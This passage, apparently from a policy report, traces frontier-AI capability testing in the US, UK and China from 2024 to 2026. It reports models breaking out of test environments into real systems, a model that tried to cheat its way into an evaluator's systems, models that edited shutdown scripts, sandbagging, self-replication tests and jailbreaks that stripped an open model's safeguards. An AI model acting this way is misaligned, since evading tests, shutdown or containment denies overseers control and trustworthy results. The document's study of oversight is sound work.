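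Testers need versions with reduced safeguards because an ordinary commercial model will usually refuse to plan an attack on a power station. Testing only that model shows how reliably it refuses. If an attacker finds a jailbreak or steals the weights, the danger depends on what the model can do once it stops refusing.

The testers next gave the model tasks that had known solutions. In December 2024, the American and British institutes reported on OpenAI's o1 model. The American hacking test consisted of 40 public exercises of a kind that security specialists use for practice. o1 solved 18 of them (45 per cent), while the best of the earlier models used for comparison solved 14 (35 per cent). The institutes also tested o1's abilities in biology and in software and AI development.

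A comparison like this shows that a new model is better at hacking than an old one, but not whether it is dangerous. Solving four more exercises might make no difference to a real attacker, or might require the one skill attackers had lacked. Someone has to decide in advance which score would be alarming, and the public results did not include such a threshold.

American law attaches no consequence to a bad test result. Shevlane and colleagues wanted a bad result to delay training or release, but the centre can only tell the company what it found. Sometimes that is enough to get a problem fixed. In September 2025 OpenAI said the centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. An attacker could have used the flaws to take over the systems the agent was working on. The finding was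 useful, but it concerned a weakness in a product more than a dangerous ability in a model. There would be stronger evidence that the tests change decisions if a company had postponed a release because of the centre's findings, but no such case seems to have come to light.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the order of 2 June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to put a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company first gave the model to a limited group of organisations that could use it to find and repair flaws in important software. The Post's report on Burns cited Mythos as an example of the new models whose risks the centre was supposed to assess. Governments have worried about hackers for decades, so officials with little interest in AI safety in general could easily recognise the danger of a model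 that can exploit software flaws.

The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a government process for finding out whether a model is exceptionally good at hacking and then letting defenders use it first, as Anthropic had just done with Mythos. Mythos very probably influenced the order, though the text does not mention it.

Section 3 gave three bodies 60 days to build the system: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret systems; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. The order requires them to consult the Secretary of Commerce, through the director of NIST, but does not mention the testing centre.

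The three bodies had to develop a classified process for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the designation after consulting other officials. They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers, which would work roughly like this:

1. A developer that is building a powerful model asks the government whether the model qualifies.
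2. The NSA's director decides, using the classified benchmark.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the partners use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure.

After that, the developer can release the model to everyone else. The order states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer can therefore skip the procedure, or complete it and release the model regardless of what the government finds.

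Other parts of the order are meant to help defenders use their head start. Agencies must make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury must form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate how they search for software flaws and distribute patches.

Giving trusted partners early access to a model is a sensible response to hacking. If a hospital uses the model to find a flaw in its software in June and patches it, an attacker who gets the same model in August can't exploit that flaw. Early access would help much less against biological weapons, because nobody can patch the population against a new pathogen in a month. That danger calls for safeguards on the model itself, or a decision not to release it. Early access also does nothing about a model that resists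 its developer's control, and might let it do harm in more places.

The June order uses a measure of capability instead of compute, which avoids the drift that affects FLOP thresholds. A small, efficient model qualifies if it hacks well enough. But a regulator can use a compute threshold to identify which developers to approach, whereas the order leaves it to developers to approach the government. A company that doesn't want to know its score, or doesn't want the government to know it, can avoid testing by not requesting it.

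### Thirty days instead of ninety

The draft that the White House pulled in May reportedly provided for access up to 90 days before release. The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days, or 28 calendar days, as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. By that standard, a tester who gets the full 30 days can finish one round of tests, which leaves the company two days to respond before its partners receive the model. In 90 days, the tester could complete a round, the company could spend a month on fixes, and the tester could check whether they had worked.

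The wording of the signed order complicates the comparison. "Up to" 30 days is a maximum, so a company that offered three days would still be within the framework. But the window ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, and the government could keep testing until the public release if the developer agreed.

### A framework that few people have read

The agencies finished the framework by 1 August, as the order required. Two days later an official confirmed this to reporters but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House arranged to discuss the framework with companies the next day. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as voluntary assessments of a model's offensive abilities.

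The benchmarks and the threshold are classified. The framework is not, but the White House has kept it private (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. Stan (2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*) reports that officials had previewed the framework with selected companies and had generally left out smaller and open-source developers. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026) and on 6 October, when two Democratic senators were asking how far the industry had influenced it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

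There are good reasons to keep a hacking benchmark secret. A company that knew the exercises could train its model to score just below the threshold, and a hostile state could learn which attacks the NSA considers difficult. Neither reason applies to the rest of the framework, which should explain how to apply, how long the government keeps a model and how it chooses partners. A small developer needs that information more than Google does. Publishing it would also help outsiders judge whether the large companies shaped the procedure to suit themselves.

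Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors. The order also contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, who get the most capable models before their competitors do. The federation proposes that NIST publish such criteria and that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. This is one of the more practical suggestions because the NSA could accept it without making the benchmark public.

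The NSA has a further conflict of interest. It gathers foreign intelligence partly by exploiting software flaws, so it might want to use the same hacking abilities that it assesses as a danger. The order makes government access subject to "use" requirements, so a developer could presumably forbid the NSA from using its model for espionage. It is unknown whether any developer has done so.

### The end of the public reports

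A week after the June order, news broke that the testing centre had to stop publishing its evaluations. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), which relies on the Wall Street Journal, reports that the instruction came from Trump administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, and was to last until the government had carried out the order. The Standing says the centre had published more than 40 evaluations, but that number probably covers all the evaluations it had completed, including some on models that companies had not released.

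Companies could still submit models, but outsiders would no longer see most of the results. The order does not make entirely clear who decides what the developers themselves see. It provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", then gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, took this to mean that the director decides when to share, but the phrase could also refer only to the decision that a model is covered.

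Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June to defend the centre. He argued that public findings help later researchers, and that the centre had shown American developers and businesses the security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He wanted the NSA and the centre to work together, and asked the administration to let the centre publish as much as possible. By August, OpenAI had also urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. That month, according to ABC News, Congress began to ask why the reports had stopped.

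Unlike the compute reports of 2024, the testing centre's reports had defenders, including a senator from the president's party and one of the companies under test, but they still stopped and had not resumed by November. Public support may have helped keep the centre open, but it did not protect the reports, which the White House could end with an instruction. A statute requiring the centre to publish its results, with exceptions for real secrets, would have made the reports harder to stop.

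Budd's defence also shows how the purpose of the public work had changed. The institute's first reports were about the dangers of new American models. Its successor's best-known reports compared Chinese models with American ones and warned businesses about the Chinese ones. Those warnings were useful to companies choosing a model, and weaknesses in a widely used Chinese model are a security problem. But the warnings also served the administration's aim of beating China in AI, and the originators had not designed the tests for that purpose.

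### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

During the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed cases in which models under test had reached systems outside their test environments. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked for compulsory independent audits and for safety standards set and enforced by the government. The groups regarded the companies' voluntary transparency commitments as progress, but thought such commitments would go only as far as the companies allowed.

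On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary pact instead. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft, which had signed a testing agreement in May, is not among them. The accord, which Trump posted on his social network, has one page of text and one page of signatures.

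The accord describes four layers of control that companies with frontier models should have:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
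- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them

The accord goes further than the June order in some respects. It covers biology, chemistry and alignment, begins during training, and includes the internal audit that most company frameworks lacked when Stelling and colleagues scored them. It also provides for an independent auditor, which the coalition had asked for two weeks earlier, though the coalition had wanted a legal duty. But the accord has no capability thresholds or if-then commitments, so an auditor could find every control working at a company about to release something very dangerous.

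The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices. The Commerce Department had created an office for much the same purpose in 2023, but the office has no role under the reported terms. The accord creates no legal duties, although it says that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. By November, the administration had not said how it would check whether they were doing so.

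*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei, a signatory, called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president. On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The second and fourth layers are meant to prevent that kind of failure. But a company whose executives ignored staff warnings in the spring could also ignore an internal audit team, and no official could penalise it because the accord is voluntary.

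### Working for the White House

Two former government officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry, even on subjects as serious as biological weapons. The Associated Press compares the centre with the federal agency that crash-tests cars, which publishes its data and sets national safety standards. An AI company's chief executive with access to the president may be better placed than a car maker to ask him to suppress a bad test result.

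Others think, with some reason, that closeness could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre has no power to stop a release, so its influence depends on whether powerful people listen to it. If its testers found that a new model could design a pathogen, a call from the president might delay the release faster than any regulator could. Trump brought the heads of six leading companies together in September, which no director of the centre could have done. The centre's ten million dollars a year is also too little to test every frontier model thoroughly, and as a small office inside NIST it has few ways to get more.

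The record so far supports the critics, though. If the reports are accurate, the White House had already removed one of the centre's directors because of a former employer, and its cyber director helped stop the publications. The centre has received no extra money since. Its closeness to the White House would be less worrying if it still published its findings, because outsiders could then notice when a result disappeared.

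### Persistence or conversion?

At first sight, there is a strong case that the ideas persisted. The administration removed "safety" from the institute's name and rejected a director with ties to Anthropic, but it later signed up three more companies for testing before release and created a system of capability thresholds, early government access and staged release. Most of this resembles what Shevlane and colleagues proposed. Adopting these measures took an alarming model, and it helped that an office with working agreements already existed, but the administration did not have to like the people who first proposed them.

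The originators still had some access, however. Anthropic, whose co-founder Jack Clark was one of Shevlane's co-authors, reviewed the framework in draft, and Amodei signed the accord. The companies had kept some of the access that independent researchers and former officials had lost.

The revived testing is also much narrower. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities, and the June order covers only cyber-offence. They wanted to test for dangerous capabilities before anyone had seen them, because the first sign of one might otherwise be a disaster. The administration acted on hacking after a model had already proved very good at it. If that pattern holds, the government won't test seriously for help with biological weapons, or for the ability to evade control, until something similarly hard to ignore happens. The centre may still be running such tests under its agreements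 with companies, but outsiders cannot check.

Conversion seems the wrong word for the benchmark, whose purpose is still to reduce harm from a dangerous model, but it fits the centre better. Hacker's theory predicts conversion where officials have a lot of discretion, and the centre's mandate was broad enough for new leaders to redirect it by instruction. They turned it first towards national security and comparisons with China, then towards results that only the government sees. The NSA's process looks more like what Mahoney and Thelen call layering, since the administration kept the old office and set up a new one beside it. The NSA could later convert the process if it came to value covered models mainly as weapons.

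One advantage of the new system over the American compute thresholds is that agencies can update it. The order tells them to "maintain" the benchmark as well as develop it, and the NSA has people who understand hacking well enough to know when an exercise has become too easy. But the agencies' mandate covers only hacking. To add biology or loss of control, the president would have to amend the order or Congress would have to pass a law.

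## The UK AI Security Institute after its change of name

Britain and the United States both founded offices to test frontier models in November 2023. Britain dropped "safety" from its office's name in February 2025, four months before the United States did. In June 2026 the White House stopped the American office from publishing its evaluations, whereas that November Britain's prime minister asked the AI Security Institute to publish a warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

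### From taskforce to security institute

The institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up in 2023 with £100 million in funding and the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair. Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit. Its original mandate covered risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the possible complete loss of human control over AI.

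Labour won the 2024 election and kept the institute. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the new name at a security conference in Munich. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the name would reflect a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, and the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with these changes.

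eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the change a significant departure from the original mandate. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* pointed to a new partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military and national security uses of AI.

Judged against the founding papers, the most worrying omission was loss of control. Kyle left it out of his examples in Munich and out of his letter to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days later (Kyle, 2025). But on the day of the letter he also told Parliament that risks might come not only from people misusing models but "from the models themselves", according to the parliamentary tracking website Parallel Parliament (2025). He was citing Bengio's *International AI Safety Report*, so an originator's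 work was still reaching him while he was removing "safety" from the institute's name.

### What the institute has studied since

The institute's publications suggest that its work on loss of control grew after the renaming. In April 2025 it released RepliBench, which tests whether a model could copy itself to other machines, an ability Shevlane and colleagues had called self-proliferation. That December it published a study of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The institute compared ten ways of detecting this in an "auditing game", where one team hides the behaviour in some models and another tries to find it. The problem affects every other test the institute runs, since a low score on a biology test, for example, is reassuring only if the model did as well as it could.

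The AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) later the same month, drawing on two years of research on more than 30 models and other AI systems. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists autonomous behaviour among the report's subjects, alongside cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, safeguards and human influence. According to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the report found that models could sometimes sandbag when testers prompted them to, but found no evidence yet that they spontaneously tried to sandbag or replicate themselves.

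In May 2026 the AI Security Institute turned to oversight, meaning the ability to audit a model before release, monitor it in use and investigate incidents afterwards. For *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, its researchers interviewed 25 experts about how robust today's methods are and how they might fail.

In July 2025 the institute also launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million international fund for outside research on making models behave as their developers intend. Anthropic was among the first backers, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026.

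The institute has been fairly open about trouble in its own tests. Its testers once accidentally set a model a hacking exercise that was impossible to solve. The institute reports that the model kept trying to cheat, and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. It did no damage. The institute stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) lists the institute, OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations whose agents went beyond their operators' intentions that summer. Narayan adds that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented all of these incidents. That conclusion is awkward for the institute because it helps companies make their models more secure.

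Its resources have grown too. An early AI Security Institute recruitment page mentions over 30 technical staff. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) puts the figure at over a hundred by October 2026. The Associated Press's comparison with the American centre implies a budget of roughly $80 million a year. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes a further £500 million in the autumn Budget, but it is unclear how much of this the institute will get, because the money also has to pay for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. A separate £115 million from the defence budget will go to AI biosecurity and to a government team that responds to incidents involving AI agents.

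### Seventeen days without access

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The institute would normally have tested such models before release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to withhold them from the British until American officials had finished their own tests. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head had helped to stop the American centre's publications in June. A senior official defended the request by saying "they're American companies".

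The Trump administration then changed its mind, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts 17 days without access. On 12 October the Cabinet Office announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models (*Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

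By then the September models had been on sale for almost three weeks. The institute could have tested the commercial versions, as any customer could, but it needs a company's help to get a version with reduced safeguards. After release, it is also too late to recommend a delay.

Without company access, the AI Security Institute could still test models that anyone can download. It found that two leading Chinese models of this kind, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If it relied on these models, it would learn of a dangerous hacking ability months after the leading companies' customers had it.

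### The frontier AI bill that has not arrived

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the few companies developing the most powerful models. In November 2024, Kyle said legislation would make their voluntary testing agreements binding. More than two years after the election, the government has not introduced such a bill, and the institute still has no legal power to make a company hand over a model.

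In the autumn of 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, to support a bill by the MP Alex Sobel to ban superintelligence, AI that could surpass people and escape their control. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government said this was not the right approach. Narayan then argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, and said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought he was overstating the law, since copyright owners can sue a developer but training on their work is unlikely to be a crime. Even a real ban on training in Britain would not cover models that American companies train in the United States and sell to British customers.

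In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, whose MPs come from three parties, examined what British law lacks. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps, including statutory access to models, independent verification of safety claims, controls on internal use, compulsory incident reporting and a power to stop. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have each filled some of these gaps, at least on paper, which leaves Britain with weaker law than theirs even though its testing office is stronger.

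Burnham's response was mainly diplomatic. On 30 November he told MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. He based this partly on a letter from the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage these risks.

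Six days later his business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a British law that would require independent testing. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he argued that most frontier development happens in the United States and China, and that Britain could lose access to the technology if it acted alone.

Reynolds has a point, because Washington quickly interrupted even voluntary cooperation in September. But most of the leading American companies accepted outside evaluation when they signed the EU's code, and they still sell their models in the EU. Britain is a much smaller market, so they might treat it differently. It is also hard to say what effect a testing law would have had in September. Anthropic and OpenAI could have told the White House that British law left them no choice, or released the new models everywhere except Britain.

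The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the closest thing to a frontier AI law now before Parliament. Ministers are considering whether the bill and the rules around it should cover loss of control, and how to get serious AI incidents and near misses reported. This would be useful, but the bill is mainly meant to protect hospitals, utilities, data centres and other essential services from attack. It would not give the institute a right to test a model before release.

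### The international network

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, often set up with British help. In November 2024 several governments linked their organisations to form the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from their name too, renaming the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

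The network's joint tests have mostly dealt with problems that every member can agree on. In July 2025, members tested whether AI agents leak sensitive information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks, and how much the results vary between languages. These questions concern products already in use, and loss of control was not a separate subject. Separately, the AI Security Institute announced closer cooperation with Germany and Australia in mid-2026.

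The institute's most lasting influence abroad may be Inspect, a free program it wrote for testing AI models. Other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American, use it to run their tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want Inspect to become the industry standard, with an official body certifying firms that test models commercially. On Hacker's account of why policies last, this would help the institute survive, because companies and foreign governments would have a reason to object if a British minister closed it. But they would be defending testing in general, and a firm can use Inspect to check a bank's chatbot for fraud without testing whether a model would resist being shut down.

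### The researchers who stayed

The British case seems encouraging for the idea of dangerous-capability testing. The institute has survived the end of the Conservative government that created it, a change of Labour prime minister and a change of name, and it still studies the risk that most worried the idea's originators. The politicians behind the institute have left, but most of the originators are still involved.

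Jade Leung, one of the originators, is listed as a contributor to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In September 2026 she became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the prime minister's AI taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist and another contributor, had worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The two directors who wrote to Burnham did not sign the founding papers, but they depend on researchers who share the originators' concerns.

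The institute may therefore have kept working on loss of control because these people chose to. If so, its record shows what continued access can do. The American comparison fits this reading. The Commerce Department left loss of control off its list when the originators lost influence in Washington, while in Britain these people stayed and the institute kept working on the subject. But the Trump administration was also much more hostile to AI safety than either British government, and that hostility alone could explain the difference.

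After AI agents broke out of several tests in 2026, the companies that signed Trump's accord promised to monitor alignment, and Burnham put human control at the centre of his AI policy. Frightening events can revive an idea even where its authors have little access, so the renewed interest in Britain is weak evidence of what would have happened in a quieter year.

Better evidence would come from seeing whether the institute still spent as much on sandbagging and self-replication research after Leung, Irving and their closest colleagues left and people from the intelligence services or the civil service replaced them. Figures for each team's staff and spending, from before February 2025 onwards, would show this better than a count of publications, which can stay high for a year or two while older projects finish.

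Another test is whether people outside this community take up the subject on their own initiative. Britain's interest in adding loss of control to the cyber bill is weaker evidence because the institute is advising on that work. The newer institutes abroad may be more informative, at least those with few staff from this community. The idea no longer depends on the people who first proposed it if these institutes start testing for loss of control unprompted, but it probably still does if they download Inspect and test only for fraud and leaked data.

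## Frontier-risk frameworks in China

None of the people who developed these ideas is known to have held a post in China or advised on an official Chinese draft, whereas some still hold positions of this kind in Britain. Their ideas reached China through published papers, conferences and Chinese organisations that took them up. The most active of these organisations is Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on catastrophic risks from AI.

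Bengio and colleagues had a fair amount of contact with Chinese researchers. Their writing group included Kwan Yee Ng, a Concordia researcher, and their senior advisers included two Tsinghua University professors. Bengio also spoke at a Concordia forum in Shanghai in July 2026. But this contact gave Chinese researchers more influence over an international report than it gave the originators over Chinese policy.

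### The company commitments of December 2024

Only one Chinese company, Zhipu (now known abroad as Z.ai), signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, although the organisers had approached others. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed domestic AI safety commitments. An industry alliance guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology organised these commitments.

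Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared the Seoul and Chinese texts and found similar promises, sometimes in identical words. Both groups of companies promised to test their models for severe threats, be open about what the models can do, and set up internal bodies responsible for safety. Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one.

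The Chinese text leaves out the central part of the Seoul commitments, the red lines that a model must not cross and the steps a company will take if one does. Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show support for AI after its crackdown on technology companies. The signatories instead made more detailed promises about securing data and infrastructure, and one about safety measures for open-source projects, an area where Chinese companies are especially strong.

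These promises may matter more than voluntary promises do in the West. Singer points out that the same alliance's recommendations and self-discipline pledge from 2019 and 2020 became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined the Seoul commitments in February 2025 (MLex, 2025).

### Yellow lines and red lines

The clearest textual link to the originators is in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a research paper from Shanghai. It proposes a "yellow line", an early warning that a model is approaching a dangerous capability. Models below the line need only basic testing, while those above it need stricter tests and safeguards. The paper presents the yellow line as a way to "complement and extend" existing schemes such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policies (RSPs). The safety margin in Anthropic's 2023 policy served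 a similar purpose.

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia turned this into a full Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for developers to adopt. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that a model approaching a yellow line needs more protection and oversight before its developer goes further. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on further development or public release. A model crosses one of the red lines if it makes harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread. The suggested tests for this include WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, both by American researchers. The framework is effectively an if-then commitment, although no company had promised to follow it.

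The laboratory then tested a range of models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers seven areas of risk and found that no model crossed a red line. None crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research either, but most crossed it for persuasion and manipulation. A later version with the same title (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers five areas, including deception and self-replication, both of which Shevlane and colleagues had put on their list in 2023. In the same month, several Beijing institutes published their own frontier-risk tests, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Chinese researchers therefore test for the originators' main worries, including loss of control, although none of the originators runs the work.

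A high score on the biological tests does not show that a model could help an amateur in a laboratory, which is the weakness that troubled Anthropic.

### The regulator's framework

The state has a separate document with a similar name, the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a standards committee under China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published it in September 2024 and released new versions in September 2025 and September 2026. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version as a "toolbox" of risks and countermeasures that officials could base later rules on. Version 2.0, published in 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. It was not binding either, but the Carnegie Endowment thought it might preview technical standards and possibly regulation.

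TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much more specific about loss of control. It warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that its progress might outrun human foresight and control. Citing industry reports, it describes models that altered the shutdown script to avoid being shut down, models that deliberately did worse when they recognised a test, and models that broke out of a test environment and into real systems to raise their scores. The last case closely resembles that summer's break-ins by American models. TC260 also calls for work towards agreed rules on catastrophic AI risks.

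Other parts have little to do with the founding papers. The framework makes promoting innovation the first priority, treats illegal output as a safety problem, and lists foreign export controls on chips and software among the risks. It grades risk by a system's setting, level of intelligence and scale of use, but not by training compute. A compute threshold like Europe's would probably have missed DeepSeek in 2025 anyway.

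Binding law has moved more slowly. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but creates no new duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that TC260's working group on AI safety discussed 16 proposed national standards in May 2026. Experts have drafted AI laws, but these are only proposals.

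The courts may matter sooner. Yablonskaya's *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* describes a Supreme People's Court opinion requiring anyone harmed by generative AI software to show that the provider was at fault. The official commentary adds that developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. A court could then consider whether a developer had followed recognised safety practice, which would give even a voluntary framework some legal force.

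### A framework for models that anyone can download

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which removes many of the safeguards that Western frameworks rely on. Anthropic can screen requests, close an account or withdraw a model, but a developer that has released the weights has no such control over copies that other people run.

In November 2026 Concordia and Z.ai published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. In it, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) adopt the red and yellow lines from the second version of the Shanghai framework, published that July, but argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing them at a lower level of capability than a closed one. A closed model might know enough to help with a weapon but reliably refuse. If the same model's weights are open, its safety depends on how well those refusals withstand attempts to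 remove them. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples undid a state-of-the-art method for making models forget dangerous knowledge. They therefore want developers to strip out their own model's safeguards before release and measure what it can do without them.

The result places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, it should release the model in stages or only to vetted users. In the red zone, it suspends the release until it has reassessed the model. If it turns out after release that a model belongs in the red zone, the developer cannot take it back, and the rest of society has to adapt.

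Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of the risks they analyse because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, though they say they will add it if such evidence appears. Leaving it out is debatable, because if a model turned out to resist human control, its developer could shut down a closed version but could not reach copies of an open one on thousands of private machines.

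| Document | Likely source | What it kept | What it left out | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company commitments, 2024 | Seoul commitments | Testing, transparency, safety teams | Red lines and what happens if a model crosses one | Data security, open-source safeguards |
| Shanghai framework, 2025 | Anthropic's RSP, American tests | Early warnings, limits, restrictions on release | A company bound to follow it | Its own system of coloured zones |
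| TC260 framework, 2024 to 2026 | Earlier Chinese policy, reported incidents | Loss of control, hacking, evaluation | Training compute as a criterion for grading risk | Illegal content, supply chains |
| Open-weight framework, 2026 | Shanghai framework, Western research on open models | Red and yellow lines, staged release | Analysis of loss of control | Lower thresholds for open models |

### What developers have done

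None of the twelve companies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* is Chinese. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists frameworks for five Western companies but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai has since put its name to the open-weight framework, but that document recommends practices to the whole industry and does not specify what Z.ai itself must do.

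The best evidence of changed conduct is Z.ai's delayed release of the weights for GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August 2026. Z.ai withheld them because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. Z.ai reported that the model scored 54.4 on a test of exploiting such flaws, up from 24.4 for the previous version (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Vetted security partners tried the model first, and Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, later than it had said it would. A Concordia researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying open weights for safety reasons.

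The delay gave defenders a short head start, but the safeguards on the released model seem to have been poor. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past these safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated attacks. The same techniques failed against protected Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor with an interest in making open models look dangerous. But they also cite an assessment by the American testing centre that ranked GLM-5.3 above other open-weight models at hacking. The centre published it in September as an exception to the halt on its reports.

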